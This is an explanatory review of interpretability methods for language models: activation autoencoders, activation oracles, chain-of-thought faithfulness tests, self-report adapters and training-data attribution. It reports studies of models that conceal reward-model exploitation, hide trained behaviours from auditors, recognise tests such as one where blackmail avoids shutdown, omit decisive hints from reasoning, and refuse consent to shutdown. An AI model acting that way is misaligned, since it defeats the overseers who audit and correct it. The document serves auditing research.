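In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced each specific claim in an explanation with a false alternative and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. The replacement made a detectable difference for only about 2% of 1,517 claims, which is a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. Yet the explanations as a whole scored well. Probes recovered the general subject of a text from the activation about three times as accurately as its specific facts. Many of the details may not be in the activation, in which case the verbalizer has to leave them out or invent them.

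Dingeto also found hidden codes, which Anthropic had not. He trained small autoencoders on artificial texts whose content he knew exactly, and in all five runs the reconstruction came to depend on some false wording. When he switched to a reconstructor that had not trained with that verbalizer, most of the dependence on the false wording disappeared, but the dependence on true claims remained. Hidden codes are therefore possible, though nobody has shown that the released autoencoders use them. Anyone who trains a new autoencoder can test for them by switching reconstructors in the same way.

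Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a more direct test, comparing how closely the reconstructor reproduced an activation from its own explanation and from a rival one. When the rivals were explanations of other conversations, the correct explanation won all 320 comparisons. When the rival was the same explanation with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", the original won only 60.2% of the time. Guessing would win 50%, and with 35 conversations the difference could be due to chance.

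Lightly paraphrasing an explanation increased the reconstruction error more than changing one claim to a false one did. The error is the angle between the rebuilt activation and the real one. The false claim increased it by an average of 0.06 degrees, light paraphrasing by 1.78 degrees, and substituting an explanation of another conversation by 23.86 degrees.

Denamganaï had to assume that the original explanations were true, a weakness in the contest that he partly acknowledges. If most claims from verbalizers for this model are false, as *How robust are natural language autoencoders* found, many of his comparisons may have been between two false claims, with no true one for the reconstructor to favour. Some of the result may therefore reflect bad explanations rather than a reconstructor that cannot recognise good ones, though bad explanations would not help a reader either.

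### Claims about what the model was thinking

People can detect a false quotation by comparing it with the input, but they have no similar record for checking claims about what the model suspects or intends, which are often the most important claims.

Anthropic tests its models in invented scenarios, including one where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. If the model recognises the test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would behave in a real situation. In some cases the model's written reasoning expressed no suspicion, but the explanation of its activations included the phrase "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Explanations indicated that the model was aware of being tested in 26% of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with under 1% of the real conversations Anthropic examined.

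Nobody can observe whether the model suspected a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should affect its suspicion. They rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, and they steered the model towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. Measured awareness mostly changed as expected. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that it would change in the same way if the activation recorded only that a prompt looks artificial.

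The objection is right about the word "belief", but an activation that only tracks artificial-looking prompts would still worry an auditor if it also changed how the model behaved. The researchers advise using the measure only to compare conditions. A rate of 26% doesn't mean the model was 26% sure of anything. On the blackmail test, awareness appeared less often in the explanations than in the model's written text, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

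They also tested whether the method helps with an investigation that has a known answer. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. An AI agent then had to discover the motive behind these habits.

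Agents with an autoencoder but no access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even with other interpretability tools. The autoencoder helped agents connect odd habits to their causes more often, but it did not significantly increase the number of habits they found. It also raised the success rate of agents that could search all of the model's training data. It did not help agents that could search only the part containing the invented documents, where a simple query often found those documents almost at once. The layer also mattered, because autoencoders trained at a later layer produced no mention of reward models.

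The verbalizer in this test started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights contained traces of the fictional study. Some of its answer may have come from those weights instead of the activation. An auditor who wants to know what a model has learned could use information from either source. But the difference matters when explaining one output, because a fact stored in the verbalizer's weights may have had nothing to do with that output. Denamganaï cites experiments by Li and colleagues in which models' descriptions of activations often reflected the describing model's knowledge instead of the target model's.

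*Explaining SAE features with foreign natural language* translated 45 features of a Qwen model into the activation space of Gemma, a different open model, and Gemma's verbalizer gave plausible explanations of them. The two models may represent many things in similar ways, which would be good news for the method. But the result also shows that a verbalizer can produce sensible text about a model it was never trained to read, so fluent, relevant text is weak evidence that its explanations are correct.

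### Putting questions to an activation

The reader can't choose what a verbalizer describes, so the description may leave out what they want to know. An activation oracle is a language model that takes an activation and a question, such as "What language is this text in?", and answers the question. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen et al., 2025) introduced the name.

Oracles need more supervision than autoencoders, because somebody has to supply questions with known answers. Researchers can get these by putting the answer into the input themselves. If a conversation begins with a request for a paradox about quantum mechanics, they know what an oracle should answer when asked about the subject of the reply. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists three parts of the standard training data:

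- conversations paired with questions and answers
- yes-or-no classification tasks
- ordinary text, from which the oracle learns to predict the tokens before or after a series of activations

*Activation Oracles* used about a million training examples, but training took little compute because it adjusted only a small set of added weights. Training an oracle for Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights, took the equivalent of 90 hours on one graphics processor. The joint training of an autoencoder for the much smaller Gemma 3 took 576 processor-hours, or a day and a half on 16 processors.

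Oracles can reveal information that isn't in the current conversation. Denamganaï notes that Karvonen and colleagues used them to recover secrets that researchers had trained into a model and that never appeared in its conversations. An autoencoder could do this too, but its reader would have to wait for the secret to come up.

The question is also an oracle's main weakness, because it suggests an answer. If the researchers had asked an oracle whether the model had inferred that the user was Russian, a "yes" might have been only a reasonable guess. The verbalizer's explanations mentioned Russian unprompted, which is better evidence. The researchers also had no reason to ask about Russian until they saw those explanations.

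Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by 10%. When they asked one oracle why a model had responded as it did to a query about bypassing electronic locks, it gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. They found the oracles' fabrications harder to spot than the verbalizer's, because an oracle fits them to the question. The training method was simple, so oracles trained with a better one may do better.

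*Building Better Activation Oracles* describes a harder problem to detect, in which an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activation and then answers from that text, as any reader of the conversation could. The answer may be correct, but an auditor learns nothing from it about what the model was doing with the text. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) compares oracles whose training differed only in which version of a model supplied the activations, and reports blind spots for particular concepts. An auditor should therefore find out where an oracle's training activations came from before treating its failure to mention a concept as evidence that the concept is absent.

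Some of these problems have partial remedies. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, then repeats the question with the two options reversed and averages the results, in case the oracle favours the option it read last. This removes one bias but cannot show that the oracle is reading a belief. Simpler methods are also worth trying first. Denamganaï describes AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, on which tools that only converse with a model did better than tools that read its activations, including oracles.

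### Turning a sentence into a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using explanations to generate hypotheses and then checking them by another method. Suppose a lender uses a language model to assess applications, and the explanation for one refusal mentions the applicant's age. The lender should first check whether the application states her age. If it does, the explanation may merely summarize the input, as much verbalizer output does. The lender can then check whether explanations at neighbouring tokens also mention age, and whether explanations for accepted applicants mention it just as often.

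As with the probe that could recover an applicant's age from an unused unit, none of this shows that age affected the decision. To find out, the lender must change the age and run the model again. If the decision stays the same, the lender should not give age as the reason, however often it appears in the explanations. If the refusal becomes an acceptance, the lender can report that result to the applicant without mentioning the autoencoder. She could use that result to contest the decision, but a verbalizer's paragraph would be of very little use to her.

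A verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, which limits how often anyone can start this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. The method suits a developer who has one strange output, such as the replies in Russian, and no idea where to look. A lender with thousands of refusals would do better to vary the applications directly.

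*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that the advice to check hypotheses works best where people need it least. Researchers can check an explanation of a rhyme or a sum by steering or with an attribution graph. They have much less evidence for checking an explanation that suggests a model is hiding a goal, because they cannot look up the true goal of a model in ordinary use. Such an explanation must at least predict something observable, such as that the model will behave differently when it has reason to think nobody is watching. An auditor can test that prediction and should drop the explanation if it fails. If nobody can derive a prediction from the explanation, the auditor should not use it as evidence for or against the model.

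## Asking the model for its own account

Although reading a language model's activations requires access to its files, anyone with a chat window can ask it why it gave an answer. The reply is usually in clear, confident English, but it is more output from the same network, so an auditor has to test it like any other explanation.

### Before the answer, after it, and about training

Suppose the lender's language model reads an application, writes a page of reasoning and refuses credit. The applicant asks why, and the model gives a reason. Later, an auditor asks the model how training on the lender's records changed its behaviour. The page of reasoning and both answers might mention debts, but different facts would determine whether each is true.

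A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes before its answer. This page of reasoning becomes part of the input from which the model computes the refusal. The reasoning is faithful if the refusal depended on its steps and nothing decisive is missing. An auditor can test the steps by editing them, for instance by lowering the debts stated halfway down the page, and letting the model continue. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments of this kind on Claude models, in which researchers cut the reasoning short, paraphrased it or inserted mistakes. Omissions are harder to find because there is no text to edit.

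The applicant receives the reason after the model has refused the application, so the reason cannot have contributed to the refusal. The reason is faithful if it describes what did contribute. One test of faithfulness is whether the reason helps someone predict the model's decisions on similar applications.

A report about training describes a general tendency rather than one decision. Suppose the model reports to the auditor that it has become stricter with people who moved recently. That report is faithful if the model is stricter with them now and was not before the lender trained it. Checking this requires both versions of the model and a set of test applications.

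### How Claude added 36 and 59

Researchers can rarely compare a model's own account with its internal steps, but Lindsey and colleagues did so for a simple sum. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

The attribution graph showed two paths running side by side.

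| Path | Steps in the graph | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rough size | "Add something near 57", then "something near 36 plus something near 60" | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | "Ends in 6" and "ends in 9", then "6 plus 9" | The sum ends in 5 |

The labels are approximate, so 59 appears as "near 57" and "near 60". Together, the two results determine the answer, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

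The model did combine the 6 and the 9, as it said. But the graph has no step for carrying the 1, because the rough estimate already covers the tens. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the answer in the conversation where they asked for the explanation and found the same features as in the bare sum, so the model had not switched to the schoolbook method there. Attribution graphs can miss steps, so the model may still have carried the 1, but the two paths explain the answer without it.

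A model can calculate one way and describe another because it learns the two skills separately. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people wrote, which describe carrying. It had no such guide for calculating sums internally, so training kept whatever weight adjustments produced correct answers. Ordinary training has no step that compares the explanation with the calculation and corrects any difference.

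The model may still have access to some of what it did, because its attention can bring in information from the position where it computed 95 while it writes the explanation. But training would reinforce using that information only if it helped predict the next words, and it probably seldom helps predict a textbook's account of addition.

The same sentence about carrying could be faithful if the model wrote it before the answer. The model would then have "15, carry the 1" in its input and could use those digits to work out the tens. Whether it uses them varies from problem to problem. Anthropic found that when a problem required the square root of 0.64, Claude's written steps matched its internal features, which included features for the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of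 one. When given a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards to produce steps that would lead to that answer.

### How often models mention a hint

Few outputs have a graph to compare with, so most tests of written reasoning plant a cause and check whether the model mentions it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) sets out a typical design:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
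2. Ask again, adding a sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", where C is a random option other than B.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to C.
4. Check whether the reasoning mentions the professor.

In the cases that remain, the hint probably made the difference, so a full account of the answer should include it.

Much of this work concerns reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that these models mentioned hints significantly more often than ordinary models. But according to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a 2025 Anthropic study found rates as low as 25% for some kinds of hint. That study included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

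A rate from one such test does not show how faithful a model's reasoning is in general. According to *Lie to Me*, faithfulness depends on how the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning interact.

Which text the reader sees also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* searched for words related to the hint and found them in 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A company that shows its customers only the answer would remove most of the mentions. Counting words is a crude method, though, because a model may mention the professor in a last check of its answer even if the hint played no part in the reasoning, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* points out.

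The same paper argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose the professor's opinion leads the model to reconsider option C, and the model then writes an argument for C that its answer depends on. Every step affected the answer, and the account is incomplete rather than false. This is a fair defence of the steps, but it doesn't help someone who asks why the model chose C rather than B, because the reason was the hint, which the account leaves out.

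Omissions matter even more to developers who monitor written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. *Lie to Me* cites work in which models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because they left out key factors, a problem that was much worse in some model families than in others.

### Asking about the reasoning itself

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests whether models disclose the reasoning that influenced their answers. The researchers inserted a thought, such as "I should avoid Lincoln", into a model's reasoning before it answered. The models mostly complied. With an extreme version of the thought, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, named the usual item 7.8% of the time, down from 99.6%. The researchers then asked the models about their answers and counted how often they disclosed the thought's influence.

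| Model | Disclosure, extreme thought | Disclosure, plausible thought |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | about 71% |

The chain of thought clearly affected these answers, so an auditor who read it would have seen the cause, but one who read only the later explanation would usually have missed it, especially when the cause was one a reader would object to. Inserting thoughts is an artificial test, and a model might disclose its own thoughts more readily than planted ones. Still, the model had the planted thought as text when it wrote its explanation, so this omission is harder to excuse than the one about carrying the 1.

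### Whether explanations help predict other answers

A test with a planted cause shows only whether an explanation mentions that cause. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures how much an explanation helps predict the model's behaviour in general, and its results are more favourable.

The researchers gave 18 models yes-or-no questions based on real datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon resign. Each model answered and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer to a similar question, in which at most two facts about the person were different. They made each prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

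gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 75% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 0.05 / 0.25 = 20%. The gain is 0 for a useless explanation and negative for a misleading one.

Every model's explanations helped on 7,000 pairs of questions, with gains of 11% to 37%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points in plain accuracy. The researchers also tried explanations from other models that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations worked better, even when the other model was stronger, so they seem to contain some information about its decisions that other models lack.

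This is compatible with the addition example, in which Claude was wrong about its method. An explanation of a heart-disease answer only has to name the facts that affected the answer, and a model may be able to do that without any access to how it weighed them. Knowing which facts mattered is more useful to a refused applicant than knowing the method.

For 5% to 15% of predictions, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

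Unlike that example, the wider results mostly do not suggest that models hide their biases. In an income-prediction task, explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to mislead when a person's education changed, but changes of sex, race or age made no difference. The researchers conclude that models mainly have trouble describing how they use the most relevant facts. Their questions were short and had two possible answers, so the result may not extend to long or open-ended outputs.

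Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked at less orderly cases. Their automated system, CHIVE, searches for surprising behaviour in a model's responses, mostly to prompts from real users, and then edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 (27 billion weights) had to explain a short program with a random-number function. It gave the function's range as 2 to 9, but the true range was 2 to 11. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", which suggest a range. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts with those names and in 1 of 30 after CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

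Each investigation gave the researchers claims with known answers, such as "renaming the inputs would change the response". They counted a claim as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed it by at most 15. They used these claims to test several kinds of explanation.

Tools that read activations did not help another model, Claude Opus 4.8, predict which claims were true. It did about as well from the conversation alone as with a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder. The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. For claims where the edit had changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's text stated a cause outright only 0.6% of the time.

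Training the model to answer questions about itself worked better. Karvonen and colleagues showed models their own conversations and trained them to answer yes or no to claims of this kind. The trained models improved substantially on new investigations and also on hint tests, which they had not been trained on. That is unusual, because skill at hint tests often fails to transfer. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points on hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

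Training models to write open-ended explanations gave weaker and mixed results. Such explanations would be more useful than yes-or-no answers, because somebody has to guess the cause before asking a yes-or-no question. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that someone who has guessed the cause and can run the model would do better to edit the prompt and see whether the output changes. Their system investigates a behaviour this way for about one or two dollars, which is cheap for a developer with a puzzling error but not for a lender with thousands of refusals.

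### Teaching a model to describe its own fine-tuning

An auditor cannot learn what the lender's training did to the model from a reason the model gives or from its chain of thought. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. The difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning contains everything that changed, but it is as unreadable as an activation trace.

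Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, proposed a way for the fine-tuned model to describe the difference itself. They call it Diff Interpretation Tuning:

1. Make many fine-tuned copies of one model, each with a behaviour that the researchers chose and can describe.
2. Train a single adapter, a small set of added weights, so that every copy describes its own behaviour correctly when the adapter is attached.
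3. Attach the adapter to a new fine-tuned copy and ask the same question.

The right answer differs from copy to copy, so the adapter cannot succeed by learning one answer. It has to make each copy draw on what its own fine-tuning changed.

In the first test, each copy had a secret topic, such as American basketball, which it brought up only when the user's message began with a particular three-digit code. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 others. In the second test, they trained each copy on 100 invented news stories that expanded on one headline, and the adapter had to make the copy produce the headline, which never appeared in the stories. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. These are the scores for Qwen3-4B, a small open model:

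| Adapter | Secret topic | News headline |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on secret topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| None | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Each adapter did very well on its own task but failed on the other. Adapters for secret topics also worked with a new kind of trigger, an invisible character in the message, so they had learned more than the format of the codes. But when Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the code instead of the topic, it failed on all 100 copies of each of the five models they tried.

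They suggest that a trigger may be harder to recover because a model that checks for a code need not store it in a form that it can write out. Whatever the reason, this failure limits how well the adapter can explain a single output. If a user asks why the model started talking about basketball to her and not to anyone else, the answer is the code in her message, but the adapter can only report that the model tends to talk about basketball.

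### From one kind of behaviour to many

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make these adapters less narrow by using a larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, and a much wider range of behaviours. Some copies of the model downplayed fire risks, some always chose the cheapest house, and others made errors only when asked to correct spelling. The researchers also added a second round of training that rewarded accurate reports over invented ones.

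Their main test was AuditBench, the set of 56 models with hidden behaviours. The models' creators had trained them not to reveal these behaviours when questioned. An AI agent investigated each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. With an introspection adapter, agents succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that read the models' internals. The adapter also produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

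These results are good by the field's standards, but both figures are generous. An attempt can count as a success despite nine wrong guesses, and being right "at least once" is little evidence of how often a model gives the right description. An auditor would still have to test every guess on the model.

The adapter did less well on a model with many connected habits, a copy of Llama 3.3 trained in the same way as the Claude model with the 52 supposed biases of reward models. When Shenoy and colleagues asked this model 100 general questions, it described 16 of the 52 behaviours with the adapter and only 2 without it. It never stated its central aim, which was to get high scores from reward models, so somebody who read the 16 descriptions would have to work out what connected them.

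False reports are a more serious problem. A model with none of the behaviours in the adapter's training tends to report some of them anyway. This happens most with the original model, before any fine-tuning. Reports also depend on how the adapter was trained. Adding copies of the model with harmless behaviours to that training reduced the rate of correct reports about harmful ones from 40.5% to 25.6% on some AuditBench models, perhaps because the adapter had become biased towards harmless answers.

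There is some evidence that the adapter draws out information the model already has rather than teaching it something new. Even adding one fixed list of numbers to the activations at a single layer of a smaller model more than doubled the rate of correct reports. Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that this is introspection in the strict sense, which would require self-knowledge that the model could not have got from its training data alone.

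Making an adapter requires training hundreds of models with known behaviours. Using it on another fine-tuned version of the same model then takes little extra work, which is relevant to whether developers should supply an adapter with each model they release.

### Changes that nobody intended

Developers often worry that fine-tuning a model for one task has changed something else, for example that a customer-support model has become readier to help with fraud. They seldom need to identify a behaviour they implanted on purpose. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (August 2026), Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues tested adapters on these unintended changes.

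Yoshida and colleagues downloaded 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, a public library of models, each based on Qwen3-14B or the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma 3. They gave each model 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as cyberattacks and fraud, and scored its responses from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance. They compared this score with the original model's to determine whether fine-tuning had made the model safer, riskier or neither. They then tested whether the adapters could make each model report the direction of its own change. They also designed an adapter that receives the effect of the fine-tuning separately from the original model's calculation.

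The table gives the percentage of correct reports for models that the adapters had not met in training.

| Method | Qwen, familiar categories | Qwen, new categories | Gemma, familiar categories | Gemma, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the commonest answer | 64.6 | 48.4 | 53.7 | 51.0 |
| Probe on the activations | 66.4 | 45.0 | 50.9 | 47.1 |
| Standard adapter | 71.6 | 47.0 | 52.7 | 43.6 |
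| New adapter | 72.6 | 56.3 | 60.6 | 51.9 |

Without an adapter, the models did worse than random guessing. They did better with the new adapter than with the standard one, but for Gemma in new categories (the first row), someone who gave the same answer every time would have been right almost as often. Accuracy makes that strategy look better than it is. On a measure that gives equal weight to "safer", "riskier" and "unchanged", the new adapter scored 43.5 for Qwen, against 21.7 for giving the same answer every time. For Gemma, the scores were only 26.3 and 22.5.

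A simple probe was competitive with the adapters, and it had the best average score in a further test with familiar models and new categories. Yoshida and colleagues accept that these results show no clear practical advantage for adapters when the answer is one of a few labels. Unlike a probe, an adapter can also write a description. In all the team's tests, models with an adapter wrote better descriptions of how their behaviour had changed than models without one, according to a language model that compared the descriptions with reference reports.

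A developer could use such a description as a quick first check to choose which safety tests to run, but it does not identify what to remove from the training data. The researchers trained these adapters on descriptions of behaviour, so the adapters never learned to identify training documents. Even the news adapter recovered only the headline that 100 stories shared, not any of the stories. An adapter on the early Claude Opus 4.6 might have described the model's tendency to answer some English prompts in Russian, but developers would still have had to find the untranslated responses in the training data.

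## Tracing an output back to training data

Researchers traced the Russian replies to faulty training examples, but they first had to guess what to search for. Training data attribution is meant to find such examples without that guess, by estimating how much each training example contributed to a given output.

### One answer with and without each example

Suppose a language model gives the wrong date for a battle, and a historian wants to know where the date came from. She could search the training data for documents that contain the same words as the answer, or that state the same date in any words. Neither search would show whether the answer depended on those documents. If fifty web pages repeat the wrong date, the model would probably have given it without any one of them. Attribution in the strict sense is counterfactual, meaning that it measures how the output would differ if a particular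 example had been absent from training.

A model with a single weight shows how much the answers can differ. It predicts y = w·x, and training picks the w that minimizes the total squared error on three examples, (1, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 4). The best w is the sum of x·y divided by the sum of x², or 9/6 = 1.5, so the model predicts 3 when x is 2. Retraining without each example in turn gives that example's true effect on the prediction.

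| Example removed | New w | New prediction at x = 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 8/5 = 1.6 | 3.2 | +0.2 |
| (2, 2) | 5/2 = 2.5 | 5 | +2 |
| (1, 4) | 5/5 = 1 | 2 | −1 |

The example (2, 2) lowered the prediction from 5 to 3, although a search for examples with x = 2 makes it look like the source. A search for an example that gives 3 when x is 2 finds nothing. Both searches miss (1, 4), the example that raised the prediction, because it matches neither the input nor the output.

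### Estimating the change without retraining

An influence function uses the trained model to estimate how an output would change if the model were retrained without a given document. Actually retraining a language model once for every document in its training data is infeasible. Statisticians have used influence functions since the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017.

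To derive it for the small model, let the example (1, 4) count 1 + ε times in the total error. The real training set has ε = 0, and removing the example means ε = −1. The best w is then

w(ε) = (9 + 4ε) / (6 + ε)

At ε = 0 this curve has a slope of (4·6 − 9·1)/6² = 15/36, or about 0.417. The influence function uses this slope all the way to ε = −1, which gives an estimate of 1.5 − 0.417 = 1.083 for w and 2.167 for the prediction. The estimated fall in the prediction is 0.833, while the true fall is 1.

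For a neural network nobody can write down w(ε), but there is another way to get its slope. Let each example's loss be ½(wx − y)². Write L for the total loss, ℓ for the loss on the chosen example, and a dash for a slope with respect to w. At the best w the slopes balance:

L′(w) + ε·ℓ′(w) = 0

Raising ε slightly upsets the balance, and w has to move to restore it. How far it moves depends on the curvature H, which is the rate at which L′ changes as w changes:

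dw/dε = −ℓ′/H

Here ℓ′ is (1.5 − 4)·1 = −2.5 and H is 1² + 2² + 1² = 6, which gives 0.417 again. The output is f = 2w, so f′ is 2, and removing the example changes the output by about

Δf ≈ f′ · H⁻¹ · ℓ′ = 2 × (1/6) × (−2.5) = −0.833

The same formula works for a network with many weights, where f′ and ℓ′ are gradients (lists with one slope per weight) and H is a table with a row and a column for every weight.

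The estimate falls short because it uses the curvature of all three examples, 6, although only 5 remains after the removal. In a large dataset one example hardly affects the curvature, but here (2, 2) supplies 4 of the 6 units. The formula estimates that removing (2, 2) would raise the prediction by 0.667, when the true rise is 2. It therefore ranks (1, 4) as the most influential example, though removing (2, 2) has twice the effect.

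### Why large models need approximations

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied the formula to language models with up to 52 billion weights. The full curvature table for the largest model would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, making it far too large to store, let alone invert.

They used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and assumes that the activations entering a layer are independent of the slopes of the loss at the layer's outputs. This replaces each layer's table with two much smaller ones. For a layer the size of those in Llama 3, with 8,192 inputs and 28,672 outputs, the full table would have about 55 quadrillion entries, while the two smaller ones have about 889 million between them. A final step rescales the result to fit the real curvature better.

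A deeper problem is that the formula assumes training ended at a single best setting of the weights. Developers usually stop training before that, and many settings may fit the data equally well. In that case, the loss has no curvature in some directions, and the formula would divide by zero. Researchers usually add a small constant to the curvature to avoid this. In the one-weight model, adding 1 changes the estimated fall from 0.833 to 5/7, or 0.714.

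With this constant, the formula estimates how the model would change if it adjusted to the example while staying close to its present weights and outputs. Grosse and colleagues tested their estimates against that quantity because retraining without each example would have taken too much computation. They did not establish how well the quantity matches what happens in real training, and they expected it to miss large reorganisations inside a network.

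### The examples behind an answer

In one case, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said it would prefer to go on existing and learning. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential training passages shared phrases with this reply, such as "continue existing", but were about topics such as coalition politics. For a model with 52 billion weights, the most influential passage came from a story in which a computer called Hal seems lonely and pleads with its crew to stay. Another influential passage described a man close to death in a desert.

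The same thing happened with an arithmetic problem about a girl selling clips to her friends. The smaller model's passage came from a court case about the clips that hold up a lift. One of the larger model's top passages contained a calculation of the average number of friends in a group.

Grosse and colleagues concluded that when a model plays a role, it mostly imitates similar behaviour in its training data and is not planning anything sophisticated. The Hal passage fits that conclusion, but it is evidence of how such a reply became possible, not of why the assistant gave it. The models they studied had not yet been trained as assistants, and all were smaller than the model that wrote the reply. The team also searched only part of the training data.

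The influence was spread across many passages. In the model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of the five million passages, or 50,000 passages, carried between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the question. An influence of 1 means that one more copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the whole reply by about 2.7. For the eight questions that the team plotted, no passage reached 1, and few exceeded 0.1, which would raise the probability by about a tenth.

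Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) later tested influence functions on several tasks in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* and found that the method performed poorly in most settings. They blamed errors in approximating the curvature of the loss and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged. More fundamentally, they argued that a change in a model's weights need not produce a corresponding change in its behaviour, a problem that more accurate calculations would not fix.

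### Following the training run

Some methods avoid assuming that training reached a best setting by following the steps training actually took. Suppose the one-weight model is at w = 1.5 and takes one more training step, which moves w by 0.05 times the slope. If that step leaves out (1, 4), w drops by 0.05 × 2.5 = 0.125. The next step uses all three examples and moves w part of the way back, which shrinks the gap from 1.5 to 0.0875, and the step after that shrinks it to 0.061. These methods calculate the first change and then track its effect through every later step to the end of the run.

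Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, sorted the errors of such methods into three groups. Some come from a formula that doesn't match the real training procedure, some from treating curved relationships as straight lines, and a small remainder from rounding and unpredictable hardware. The worst mismatch was in the optimizer, the rule that turns slopes into changes to the weights. Existing formulas assumed the simplest rule, SGD, but most developers use AdamW, which keeps running averages of earlier slopes and scales the step for each weight separately.

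The team derived a formula for AdamW and tested both formulas by leaving an example out of one training step and running the rest of training as before. The table shows the rank correlation between estimated and true effects, where 1 means the estimates rank the examples in exactly the right order. The learning rate sets the size of each training step.

| Model | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
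|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion weights) | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion weights) | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Most of the remaining error came from the straight-line approximation, and it grew with the learning rate and the number of training steps remaining. An estimate is therefore less reliable for a document used early in a long run than for one used near the end. The test also leaves a document out of only one step, while people usually want to know what would have happened if the document had never been used. These are different questions if training repeats the document.

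### Gradient methods in 2026

Most other methods still compare the gradient of the output with the gradient of each training example. A single gradient can have as many entries as the model has weights, so this takes a lot of computation and memory. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a library that runs several of these methods on models of up to 110 billion weights, using four graphics processors. The calculation therefore fits on modest hardware, but the speed tests scored only 512 training passages per run, far fewer than the billions of documents a full search could involve.

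Another approach trains the model on the output and measures how its loss on the training data changes. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) make two copies of a model. They train one for ten steps to make the generated text more likely and the other for ten steps to make it less likely. They then measure the loss of both copies on every training passage and rank the passages by the difference. This avoids calculating a gradient for each passage.

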